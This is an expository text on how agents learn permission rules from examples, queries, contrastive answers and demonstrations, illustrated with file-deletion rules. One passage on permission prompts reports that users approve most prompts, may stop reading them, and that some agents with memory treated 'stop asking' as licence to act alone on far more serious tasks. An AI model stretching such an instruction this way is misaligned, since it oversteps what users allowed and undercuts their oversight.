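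Gao and colleagues proposed a related method, preference-based teaching, in which the learner ranks the rules and chooses the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher doesn't have to eliminate rules that the learner ranks below the correct one. If the agent ranks narrower rules higher, the user can teach "old and backed up" with just the two permissions. The same approach teaches any list of requirements with at most two examples, however many attributes there are. Zilles and colleagues think most people would reason this way. A helpful teacher would have varied any attribute that didn't matter, so the values that both examples share must matter.

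The table shows how many examples the hardest rule in each of three sets needs. The middle column assumes the best possible ranking, and the last column assumes the best ranking for a teacher who can only give permissions.

| Rules the agent considers | Any learner that fits the examples | Learner with a ranking | Learner with a ranking, permissions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 244 lists of requirements | 32 | 2 | 2 |
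| "Anything", and "anything but this kind" for each of 32 kinds | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| "Up to x megabytes", where x can be any real number | No finite number | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a user can teach the rule to an agent that always prefers the lowest limit by permitting a file of exactly x megabytes. Without that preference, no finite number of refusals is enough, because the limit could always be slightly above x and still below the smallest file the user has forbidden. Gao and colleagues show that recursive teaching also fails here, because there are infinitely many rules and no easiest ones to set aside first. On finite sets of rules, the two methods need the same number of examples.

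Permissions alone are enough if the learner prefers narrower rules and every rule has one of Angluin's tell-tales. Two permissions can serve as the tell-tale for a list of requirements. Among the 33 rules, the rule "anything" needs all 32 permissions, because each possible exception makes a slightly narrower rule.

So an agent can learn from one permission that nothing is forbidden, but only if the user could have refused something. If the user can only give permissions, the absence of refusals is not evidence that everything is allowed. Being able to give negative examples can therefore save the teacher 31 examples, even if the teacher never gives a negative one.

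The teacher can rely on fewer examples only if they are right about the learner. An agent that preferred broad rules would take the same two permissions to mean "anything". An agent would also be wrong to conclude that nothing is forbidden if the user just hadn't mentioned the exception yet. Giving all four examples protects against both misunderstandings, so the two near misses are still worth including when the user doesn't know how the agent will interpret what they leave out.

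### How far cooperation can go

At some point, a shared assumption between teacher and learner becomes a code. In 1996, Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a test for this that most later work has adopted. Once a learner has guessed the right rule from the teacher's examples, further correct examples must never change its guess. Preference-based teaching passes this test. The list of 496 pairs fails because, if the user pointed to the agreed two files and then to a third, the agent would have three pairs to look up.

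In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) asked how few examples a teacher could need while still passing Goldman and Mathias's test. Their answer is non-clashing teaching, in which the teacher may use any examples that keep rules from clashing. Two rules clash if each fits the examples the teacher would use for the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that no method that passes the test can teach with fewer examples.

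In the simplest case, there are two files, a and b, and four possible rules about which are permitted. The teacher forbids a to teach "neither", forbids b to teach "only a", permits b to teach "only b", and permits a to teach "both". Each verdict fits two rules, but no two rules clash, so a learner that knows the scheme needs one example instead of two. If the agent considered every possible set of the 32 kinds of file, non-clashing teaching would need 16 examples, while recursive and preference-based teaching would need 32.

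That still looks like a code to me. Forbidding b would have been just as natural a way to say "neither", so the teacher and learner must have agreed in advance to use a. Zilles and colleagues had proposed a different test, under which the teaching method can't depend on how people name or order the cases. The two-file scheme fails it, because swapping the names a and b changes the example for "neither". Non-clashing teaching therefore better describes a limit on what cooperation could achieve than how anyone teaches.

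### Does the VC dimension set a limit?

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. For the agent's 244 rules, it is five. The five files that each differ from a permitted log in one attribute show that it is at least five. A rule can forbid any selection of these files and permit the rest by requiring the log's values for only the attributes in which the selected files differ from it.

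The classical teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. For the 33 rules, the teaching dimension is 32, while the VC dimension is only one because no rule forbids two kinds of file at once. The teaching dimension can be far lower than the VC dimension when every rule permits a case that no other rule permits, because that one example is enough to teach the rule, however complicated the rules are elsewhere.

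Researchers have hoped that the number of examples would be more closely tied to the VC dimension, d, in cooperative teaching. Recursive teaching never needs more than about 39.4d² − 3.6d examples, and the same limit applies to non-clashing teaching. This limit is very loose. For the file rules it comes to 966 examples, when two are enough. Nobody has found a set of rules for which non-clashing teaching needs more than d examples, and in February 2026 *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) still listed whether one exists as a key open question.

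In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint dated 2 April 2026, Liu and Li (2026) claim to have settled the question for finite sets of rules. They consider every set of d cases and every combination of verdicts on them. Whenever only one rule fits a combination, they make that combination the rule's teaching set. They then remove every rule that has a teaching set and repeat the process with the rest. The proof depends on a lemma that, at every stage, there is at least one combination that only one rule fits.

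The lemma is false. A counterexample is Warmuth's class, a set of ten rules that appears in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper. The rules apply to five files arranged in a circle. Five of the rules each permit two neighbouring files, and the other five each permit two neighbours and the file opposite them. The VC dimension is two, so the procedure checks pairs of files. But whichever two files you pick and whatever verdicts you give them, at least two of the ten rules fit. For example, if you permit two neighbours, the file opposite them could still be permitted or forbidden. The procedure therefore stops at its first step, because it can't assign a teaching set to any rule.

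Removing rules one round at a time, each with examples that distinguish it from the rules still present, is recursive teaching. The proof would therefore also imply that recursive teaching never needs more examples than the VC dimension. This is false for Warmuth's class, where recursive teaching needs three examples, more than the class's VC dimension.

This doesn't refute Liu and Li's conclusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found non-clashing teaching sets of two examples for all ten rules, so the claim holds for Warmuth's class even though the proof fails there. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, say the general question is still open and don't cite the preprint. They prove the claim for one family of concepts, where each concept is a point in a planar network together with its immediate neighbours. Two examples are always enough to teach a concept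 in this family.

### Which examples people choose

People who teach by example rarely start with the smallest teaching set. In 2011, Faisal Khan, Xiaojin Zhu and Bilge Mutlu asked people to use pictures of everyday objects to teach a robot which ones someone could grasp with one hand. If you arrange the objects from easiest to hardest to grasp, a single cut-off separates those that can be grasped with one hand from those that can't. Two examples are enough to teach it: the last object before the cut-off and the first one after it.

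The participants mostly did something else. Khan and colleagues identified three strategies. Some people began with the clearest cases at either end and worked towards the boundary, some went along the line in order, and some showed only positive examples.

Khan and colleagues showed that starting with clear cases makes sense if the teacher wants to keep the learner's expected error low after every example and the learner doesn't yet know which features matter. Two objects on either side of the cut-off may be almost equally hard to grasp by hand but differ in colour, shape and material. These other differences make the pair a far miss, rather than a near one, unless the learner already knows what to measure. In the file example, the user can change one attribute and leave the others alone, but a teacher with a fixed set of photographs may not be able to.

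People do choose boundary cases in some tasks. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014) studied how people choose examples to teach a concept and how others learn from them. In one task, the concept was a rectangle on a screen, and teachers tended to mark points near opposite corners as positive examples. Goldman and Kearns use the same two positive examples for ranges. The relevant features in this task were obvious and the teacher could pick any point, which probably made the boundary easier to use.

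Shafto and colleagues also modelled what a learner should conclude from such choices. In their model, the teacher tends to choose examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner takes this into account. In the file example, the chance that the rule is "old and backed up" after the two permissions was 0.25 under weak sampling and 0.64 under strong sampling. This rises to 0.73 if the agent assumes that the user chose both files to help a learner that simply eliminates rules. A user who helps *that* agent would choose even more carefully, which raises the chance to 0.89, and another round of the same reasoning raises it to 0.95.

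The figure approaches 1 as the rounds continue, so the model reaches the same answer as a learner that prefers the narrowest rule. People are unlikely to reason through many rounds, but one or two are enough to make a well-chosen pair more informative than a random one. This inference also depends on the teacher choosing well. If the user had permitted two files that happened to look alike, the agent would become too confident that their shared features were required.

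Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether instructions could make people better at teaching machines. In experiments on three problems, people didn't naturally give a learning program the best examples, but their examples improved significantly when they had either a step-by-step strategy or a general rule of thumb to follow. For the file rules, a step-by-step strategy could be as short as "permit two files that differ in everything that doesn't matter, then change one thing at a time until the answer is no".

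Such instructions help most when the learner is a program that draws the right conclusion from a near miss. Most of Denny and Benjafield's students drew the opposite conclusion, so someone teaching people may also have to explain what each refusal means.

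## Learners that ask about borderline cases

Many people don't naturally choose the best examples, so a learner can choose some cases itself and ask the user whether each one belongs to the concept. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls this a membership query. In Angluin's poker example, the concept contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, so the learner asks whether one particular hand beats another.

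A learner could also state a whole rule and ask for a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Angluin calls this an equivalence query and warns that a human expert may not be able to answer it correctly. Judging a single case is usually easier than judging a whole rule.

### Searching for a limit

Suppose the user lets the agent delete files up to an unknown size limit between 0 and 1,000 MB, and file sizes are spread evenly over this range. If the agent is told whether it may delete each of n random files, the gap between the largest permitted file and the smallest forbidden one will be roughly 1/n of the range. The agent therefore needs about 1/e of these answers to misclassify no more than a fraction e of all files.

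An agent that can ask questions would start by asking about a 500 MB file. If the user permits it, the limit is at least 500 MB, so the agent asks about 750 MB next. Each answer halves the range, so about log₂(1/e) questions narrow it to a fraction e of its original size. A teacher who knows the limit needs only two examples, a file just within the limit and one just above it. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same comparison to show how teaching differs from passive and active learning.

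| Share of files misclassified | Random verdicts | Questions | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | about 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

Verdicts on randomly chosen files are inefficient because most of those files are far from the limit, and the agent could already have classified them. When the agent chooses which files to ask about, it quickly gets close to the limit, and by the eighth question it is asking about a file within 4 MB of it.

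A learner that asks about cases can never identify a rule from fewer examples than the best possible teacher would need. If a series of questions and answers identifies the rule, a teacher could have supplied the same cases and verdicts without being asked.

### Which file to ask about

In the file example, 32 rules remain after the user permits the first log. Suppose the agent considers them equally likely and asks about a file that differs from the log in k attributes. The earlier count of eliminated rules implies that 1/2ᵏ of the rules allow this file. If k is large, a permission would be very informative but unlikely. The table shows the information from each answer, weighted by the chance of receiving it.

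| Attributes changed | Chance that the user permits the file | Average information from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.34 bits |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.20 bits |

The best question is about a file that differs from an accepted file in one attribute, as in conservative focusing. If the new file is refused, it is a near miss. Five such questions are enough to identify any of the 32 rules.

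This strategy needs a permitted file to start from. Cakmak and Thomaz calculate that with six attributes, a learner that already has a positive example needs six questions, while one that starts with nothing needs between 10 and 64. The number is highest when the rule is very narrow. If the user allows only one of the 32 kinds of file, each refusal eliminates just one candidate, and by Angluin's argument an unlucky agent will need 31 questions to find it.

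The table also assumes that each attribute is as likely to matter as not. Suppose the agent instead thinks each attribute has only a 10% chance of mattering. Asking about a case with one attribute changed would then give it 0.47 bits on average, because there is a 90% chance that the user would say yes. Changing all five would give it 0.98 bits, since there is a 59% chance that none of them matters. In general, the learner should ask about a case that is about equally likely to be inside or outside the concept. When the learner knows little about which attributes matter, that case is a possible near miss.

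A person can also give the positive examples and let the learner ask about the near misses. In an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, people taught a virtual agent concepts such as "house", an object with a pink triangle on top of a square. Even with instructions, most lost track of which features they had already varied when they came to the near misses. In a second experiment, one group of ten people gave two positive examples that differed in every irrelevant feature, then pressed an "Any questions?" button and answered the agent's questions. All ten taught the whole concept, with close to the smallest possible number of examples. For "old and backed up", this method would take two permissions and two questions, the same number of examples as in the smallest teaching set.

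Questions are no better than permissions at ruling out rare exceptions. If at most one of the 32 kinds of file is forbidden, the agent may have to ask about all 32. Freund, Seung and colleagues also note that each positive result for constructed queries concerns a particular class of concepts, so it is unclear how widely these results apply.

### Asking without listing the rules

An email filter may use thousands of features, so it can't count how many rules would allow each email. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes two common approximations.

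The simpler method is uncertainty sampling. The learner trains a single model on the labels it has, estimates the probability that each remaining case belongs to the concept, and asks about the case whose probability is closest to one half. Settles describes a program that sorts messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, the program was right 81% of the time if it had chosen the messages this way and 73% if it had chosen them at random.

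The other approximation is query by committee. The learner trains several models that all fit the verdicts so far, then asks about the case on which they disagree most. The committee stands in for the version space, and Settles reports that even two or three models can work well.

The choice of members matters, though. One system from 1994 used two neural networks, one as specific as possible and the other as general as possible. In the file example, one rule would allow only files exactly like the first log, and the other would allow any file. These rules disagree about all 31 other kinds of file, so their disagreement doesn't help the agent choose between asking about a file with one change and asking about a file with five. Two rules picked at random from the 32 would disagree about a one-change file half the time, but about a five-change file only 6% of the time.

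A model that is confidently wrong won't ask the question that would correct it. If the agent is sure that the rule is "old", it won't ask about an old file without a backup. A varied committee offers some protection, but only if at least one member treats backups as possibly relevant.

### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

The main objection to membership queries is that people may not be able to answer them. Eric Baum devised a way to train small neural networks using queries. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, he and Lang reported that the method could also learn far more complicated functions than Baum had proved it could. Around 1992, they tried it on handwritten characters, with people answering the queries.

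One program that generated images and asked people to identify them failed. According to Settles, many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, give the example of a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers about such images were very inconsistent. Angluin and colleagues say this is normal, because people are often inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

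A case can be uncertain for the learner but easy for the person. An old file without a backup is a fifty-fifty case for the agent, but the user may know the answer immediately. Problems arise when the learner can keep making the difference between cases smaller, as with shades of grey in an image or megabytes in a size limit. Its questions then approach the boundary, where the person's judgement is least reliable.

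How much harm unreliable answers near the boundary do depends on the task. In the search for a size limit, a wrong answer about a file close to the limit still gives the agent a nearly correct limit. A careless answer to the first question, however, could put the limit in the wrong half of the range. If every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 60% of the time. An image classifier has to learn the shape of a boundary in hundreds of dimensions, so unreliable answers close to that boundary probably do more harm there.

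The objection doesn't apply when the answers come from something other than human judgement. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed experiments on yeast, mixed the growth medium and checked whether a mutant strain thrived. Materials for the experiments it chose cost a third as much as they would have if it had always run the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as for random experiments.

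### Making questions easier to answer

Learners can avoid asking about meaningless images by choosing from real cases. A real digit may still be hard to read, but somebody wrote it as a digit. In pool-based sampling, the learner picks the most informative cases from a large unlabelled collection. In stream-based sampling, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to ask about each.

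The disadvantage is that the collection may contain no useful case. If every old file in an archive has a backup, the agent can't find one that lacks a backup and ask about it. That doesn't matter while the agent works in the archive, but it will once the agent moves to another folder.

The agent could instead describe the case in words and ask, "May I delete old files that have no backup?" Angluin suggested something similar in 1988. If a program needs to find out whether some feature matters for diagnosing tumours, it may be unable to produce a convincing X-ray with that feature, so it may do better to ask about a general description. However, the user may answer the general question without thinking of the exceptions.

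A learner can also let people say that they are unsure. Suppose the user can't answer some questions about files with one attribute changed but can answer every question about files with two changed. The first kind of question gives 1 bit when the user answers, and the second gives 0.81 bits on average. If the user is unsure about more than 19% of the one-change files, the agent will learn more per question by asking about the two-change files, which are slightly further from the boundary.

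Questions also take up the user's time. Cakmak and Thomaz report that people often found constant questions annoying and preferred to decide when the learner could ask. An agent should therefore weigh the interruption against the mistakes that the answer would prevent.

Suppose an agent loses 100 units for wrongly deleting a file and 1 for needlessly keeping one. If there is a one-half chance that the user would permit a deletion, the expected loss is 50 for deleting the file without asking and 0.5 for keeping it. The agent does better to keep the file if it can't ask, so a question about that file alone is worth only 0.5 units. If the answer would settle what to do with 40 similar files, the question is worth 20. High stakes don't justify a question if the agent has a safe alternative and the answer won't affect anything else.

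### When the user has no settled view

So far, every question has had a correct answer. But the user may never have considered whether they would mind losing an old log with no backup. If the agent asks, the user may make up an answer on the spot, and might have given a different one the day before.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps if the user's mistakes are independent, because the agent can take the majority answer. It doesn't help if the user makes the same mistake every time. If the user is undecided, a majority of seven out of ten shows which way they lean, but not that the other three answers were mistakes.

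Angluin and colleagues study learners that ask questions and may be told "I don't know". In one version of their model, the learner's final rule can classify those cases in any way. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. They give an efficient method for learning a simple kind of requirement list in this setting, as long as the number of "I don't know" cases is bounded.

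That policy is reasonable for blurry digits but not for deleting files, because a user who is unsure whether a file is expendable hasn't said that either outcome would be fine. A model that Michael Frazier and colleagues introduced in 1994 fits this situation better. The learner has to reproduce the teacher's verdicts, which can be yes, no or "I don't know". The teacher may be unsure only about cases that their other answers leave open. In the file example, a user who has permitted deleting the first log and the colleague's document can't claim to be unsure about another old, backed-up file, because every rule still consistent with their answers allows deleting it.

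Suppose the user is unsure whether the rule should be "old" or "old and backed up". Both rules allow old files with a backup and forbid all new files, so the user is unsure only about old files without a backup. An agent that learned which files are allowed, forbidden and uncertain could handle the first two kinds itself and ask the user about each uncertain file as it came up. If the user approved one of these, the agent should hesitate to treat that as permission for the others.

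### Answers that include the closest opposite case

People who refuse a request often say what would have made it acceptable, as in "Not that one, unless you back it up first." *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive such answers. In the paper's strictest model, each verdict comes with the closest case that has the opposite verdict, and the learner knows it is the closest.

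One question is enough to find a size limit, because the closest file with the opposite answer is always right at the limit. Lists of requirements are almost as easy to learn. Suppose the agent asks about a colleague's new document that is in a project folder and has no backup. The user refuses it, and the closest file they would permit is the same document, but old and with a backup. Both changes must be necessary, because otherwise a file with only one of them would be permitted, and it would be closer.

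The agent still doesn't know whether the file has to belong to a colleague, be in a project folder or be a document. It next asks about the opposite kind of file, an old log of the user's own that is backed up and in a temporary folder. The user permits it, so none of the three is required. Two questions are enough to identify any of the 244 rules, while an agent that receives only verdicts can need up to 32.

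In this example, the agent learned more from a badly flawed file than it would have from a permitted one. The closest *permitted* file to a refused one must correct all of its faults, while the closest *forbidden* file to a permitted one is a near miss that reveals only one requirement.

The method is powerful partly because the learner can draw conclusions from what the teacher didn't show. If the closest acceptable file is two changes away, every file one change away must be unacceptable. This inference only works if the learner and the teacher measure closeness the same way. Mansouri and colleagues construct an artificial class with an extra attribute that always reverses the verdict. The closest opposite case then differs only in that attribute, so the learner finds out nothing about the others and needs as many questions as it would without the extra cases.

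Some more natural rules are also difficult to learn. Suppose the user's policy is to allow anything in the temporary folder, forbid any other file with certain features, and allow the rest. Mansouri and colleagues prove that for ordered rules that switch verdict twice like this, a learner with m yes-or-no attributes may need at least 2ᵐ⁻² − 1 questions if closeness is measured by the number of attributes changed. With 20 attributes, that is 262,143 questions, whereas two are enough when the verdict can switch only once.

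A person is unlikely to find the closest opposite case every time. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) allows the case given in answer to a learner's question to be slightly off. The answer is more accurate when the question is closer to the boundary.

Suppose the limit lies between 0 and 1, and a question at distance r from the limit produces an opposite case within r²/4 of the limit. According to their formula, the learner could then locate the limit to within 0.001 in two questions, compared with about ten if it received only verdicts. Locating the limit to within one millionth would take three questions instead of about twenty. In general, the number of questions needed to locate the limit to within e grows with log log(1/e) instead of log(1/e).

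The assumption about errors is the opposite of what happened in the handwriting experiment, where people became less reliable as the questions approached the boundary. It is more plausible when the answers come from a program. Mansouri and colleagues' main motivation is program synthesis, in which one program proposes code and another checks it and returns a counterexample. The designer controls both, so the first program can be built around exactly how the second chooses its counterexamples. From a person, "not unless it has a backup" is still a useful answer, but the agent shouldn't assume that the user has considered every smaller change.

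### Language models that ask questions

Language models make it much easier to describe an informative case in terms people understand. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had a language model interview people about their preferences in three areas: which articles to recommend, how to judge a moral question and which email addresses a form should accept. In one version, the model generated edge cases and asked people to judge each one. In others, it asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions.

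People's answers in the interviews were often more informative than the instructions or labels they wrote on their own. They also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Interviews like these address the problem of unrecognisable cases, but a model that invents edge cases from a prompt doesn't necessarily calculate which one would rule out the most possibilities. And if a question raises something a person had never considered, the answer may be a new decision rather than a preference they already held.

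An agent doing a task must also decide whether to ask. In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from software-repair tasks and let agents question a simulated user who had the missing information. Asking improved performance by up to 74% compared with using the incomplete instructions alone, but the models had difficulty telling which instructions were incomplete. A simulated user also doesn't get bored or annoyed, so the improvement doesn't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

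Anthropic reported in 2026 that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the agent expected that rate for every prompt, each answer would give it only about 0.37 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when approval and refusal are equally likely. A prompt with a predictable answer can still be worthwhile, because permission prompts also exist to prevent harm. But people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts, and then an approval no longer shows that they would permit the action. They may also tell the agent to stop asking, and some of the agents with memory took this as permission to act alone on far more serious tasks.

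## Which feature makes a negative example forbidden

The user permits a file only if it meets all their requirements, so a refusal shows that it fails at least one, but not which. After the user refused a new file without a backup, the broadest rule that fit could therefore be either that all old files are permitted or that all backed-up files are. This uncertainty about which feature makes an example negative is called attribution ambiguity.

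The two rules differ on 16 of the 32 kinds of file. If the user cares only about age and the agent decides by whether a file is backed up, the agent will never repeat the deletion the user refused, but it will delete new files that have backups.

### Ten refusals with 1,024 explanations

More refusals don't necessarily help. Haussler's *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988) gives a series of examples in which each refusal doubles the number of broadest rules. Suppose the agent records 20 attributes, which we can group into ten pairs, and the user permits one file. The user then refuses ten others, each of which differs from the permitted file in both attributes of a different pair.

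Each refusal has two possible explanations, and settling one doesn't help settle the others. A broadest rule includes one attribute from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 broadest rules. In general, m such refusals leave 2ᵐ of them. If we also count the narrower rules, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules still fit. Ten near misses, one for each pair, would have left only 1,024 rules in total and a single broadest one.

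One more permission could eliminate all but one of the 59,049 rules. If the user permits a file in which the second attribute of every pair has changed, none of those ten attributes can be a requirement, so each refusal must be due to the first attribute in its pair.

The agent can store the refusals instead of the rival rules, as Hirsh proposed in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (1992), but it will be just as unsure of the reason for each refusal.

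To act on one explanation, the agent could look for the shortest list of requirements that accounts for every refusal. If five refused files have little in common except that none has a backup, the missing backup is the obvious candidate. Haussler (1986) proved in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that finding the shortest list is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which a teacher also faces when looking for the smallest teaching set. The agent can use the greedy shortcut here too, repeatedly adding the requirement that explains the most remaining refusals. If p requirements are enough to explain m refusals, this method finds a list of at most about p ln m + 1 requirements.

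An agent that does this is assuming that the user has few requirements. It will misread a user who cares about both age and backups if every new file the user has refused also lacked a backup.

Finding what rules out a negative example is harder when rules concern relations between objects. VanLehn (1989), in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts*, calls this the specialisation problem. Given a rule that wrongly accepts a negative example, the learner must find every way to narrow the rule just enough to exclude that example. Sierra, VanLehn's program for learning procedures from examples, had between 30 and 150 conditions it could add at each step. It often took 30 hours or more to handle a few negative examples, until a faster way of checking each candidate cut this to a minute or two.

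Sometimes no single added condition excludes a negative example. Suppose the program's broad rule is "contains something red", and a teacher rejects a red block standing on a green block, which stands on a table. Adding "the red thing is on something" doesn't exclude the scene, and neither does adding "there is a table". The program has to add both conditions and require that the object under the red thing is the table, which gives the rule "contains a red thing on a table".

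### Which step was wrong

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in an agent's attempt at a task. If a user reviews a forty-step trajectory of a clean-up and says "not like that", at least one step was wrong, but the user hasn't said which.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, calculated how little can be learned from an unsafe path. They divide the space a robot moves through into cells, any combination of which might be unsafe. Suppose a path crosses T cells, and the first and last are known to be safe. Learning that the path is unsafe eliminates only the combinations in which all T − 2 cells in between are safe, which are 1/2ᵀ⁻² of the total. For a path of ten cells, that is one in 256. If the path matches a safe one in all but one cell, that cell must be unsafe, which eliminates half of the combinations. The same arithmetic applies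 to a refused file that differs from a permitted one in k attributes.

In constraint inference, a learner works out unstated prohibitions from what a competent demonstrator avoided. Chou and colleagues assume that the learner, a robot, knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, and which movements are physically possible. If the demonstrator took a longer path when a shorter one was available, the shorter one must break some rule. The robot can therefore generate the shorter paths and treat them as forbidden examples without having to drive down them.

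Overlapping paths then isolate the cause. Suppose the robot could have reached its goal sooner by crossing cells A, B and C, so at least one of them is unsafe. If a second demonstration, on the way to a different goal, crosses A, and a third crosses C, then B must be the unsafe cell.

Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 cells, where the demonstrator must avoid a U-shaped area. There are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets at the start.

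| Demonstrations | Unsafe sets that fit the demonstrations | Unsafe sets that also explain the avoided shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The inferred negative examples make a large difference, but they leave two cells in doubt because no task on this grid offers a shorter path through just one of them. Either cell could be unsafe, or both.

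The same difficulty limits what a robot can learn about any large forbidden area. A path to the middle has to cross the edge, so the edge is always enough to explain why the path is forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that the robot can be certain only about places within one time step's travel of the boundary. The robot also learns nothing from a demonstrator who travels in a straight line, because no shorter path exists.

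### What a detour shows

Constraint inference depends on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Someone who walks around a lawn may be obeying a sign, keeping their shoes dry or passing a shop on the way. If a robot misjudges the person's goal, it will explain the detour by inferring a prohibition that doesn't exist.

People also take routes that are not very good. When Chou and colleagues used human drivers in a simulator, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's own path. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily to zero. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. A follow-up, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), does not require the robot to know exactly what the demonstrator was minimising.

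Several prohibitions may explain a detour, and Scobee and Sastry (2019) proposed a way to rank them in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a demonstrator takes better routes more often, with each route's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The learner then looks for the prohibition that rules out routes with the highest total probability, without ruling out any route that a demonstrator took.

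Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.5 to a person crossing a building through the lab, 0.3 through the kitchen, 0.1 through the garden and 0.1 through the corridor. It then watches five people, who all take the corridor.

| Prohibition | Share of expected routes removed | Chance that a person takes the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Stay out of the kitchen" | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| "Stay out of the lab" | 0.5 | 0.20 |
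| "Don't walk on wet floors" (lab and kitchen) | 0.8 | 0.50 |

With five people, the observations are about 98 times as likely under the wet-floor rule as under the lab rule. The method can therefore compare a ban on a place with a ban on a feature that several places share. An agent trying to explain a refusal needs to make this comparison.

However, a rule that also banned the garden would fit even better, because the corridor would then be the only way across. Fitting the demonstrations as closely as possible leads the learner to forbid everything it hasn't seen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of prohibitions, with a setting for how much a new prohibition must improve the fit to be justified. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the algorithm starts with no prohibitions and repeatedly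 adds the one that improves the fit most. Haussler's greedy method chooses requirements in a similar way.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If one of the five people had crossed the wet kitchen, the robot could not have inferred the wet-floor rule, whatever the other four did.

Later methods mostly differ in where they get their forbidden examples. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the learner repeatedly trains to earn as much reward as its current prohibitions allow. It then adjusts the prohibitions to separate the states it visits from those the expert visits, so its own shortcuts serve as the negative examples. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the number of demonstrations by having the learner seek out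 informative ones. The method was tested on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm.

Practising shortcuts can be dangerous outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead use only the safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. With this model, they generate small variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treat those variations as forbidden. Because the variations stay close to a safe path, fewer differences could explain why they are forbidden.

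Zhang and colleagues' method also uses the demonstrations directly. If a small change at some step would have earned a higher reward and a skilled demonstrator didn't make it, the path was probably at a limit there. This helps show where in the trajectory a prohibition applies. In simulated robot tasks, they report more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of data. But the method still relies on the model. If the model overestimates what the robot can do, a variation may only look better, and the learner will forbid something harmless.

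### The act, the outcome, permission and circumstances

None of these methods shows why a demonstrator stayed within a limit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A learner that applies these limits to a more powerful car should keep the speed limit and drop the acceleration limit, but the demonstrations show only that the car never exceeds either.

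A user's objection is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's report and the user objects. Each row below gives one possible reason and a similar case the user would accept if that were the only reason.

| Reason for the objection | A case the user would accept |
|---|---|
| The act | The agent leaves the report alone, and a scheduled clean-up deletes it |
| The outcome | The agent deletes the report, but the colleague can restore it |
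| Missing permission | The agent asks the colleague first, who agrees |
| The circumstances | The agent deletes the report a week later, after an audit |

The five attributes in the file example describe the report, but most of these reasons are about something else. If the user permits a deletion on Monday, after the colleague agreed, and refuses one with the same attributes on Tuesday, the two decisions will seem contradictory to an agent that records only those attributes.

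People seem to infer whether a rule forbids an act or an outcome from the range of violations they have seen. In 2016 Shaun Nichols and colleagues showed adults sample violations of unfamiliar rules and asked what the rules covered. When every sample involved someone causing an outcome, people tended to infer a rule against causing it but not against allowing it. When the samples also included someone who allowed the outcome, people inferred a broader rule against both.

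The researchers explained this with the size principle, treating each violation as a positive example of what is forbidden. They argued that if most violations children hear about are things people did rather than allowed, children could learn to distinguish doing from allowing in this way.

The same reasoning could mislead an agent whose user refuses only the worst cases. Suppose the user has refused three files, all new and without a backup, and the agent thinks the user picked them at random from everything off-limits. At first, the agent considers four prohibitions equally likely.

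| What the user forbids | Kinds of file forbidden | Probability after three refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Files that are both new and without a backup | 8 | 0.78 |
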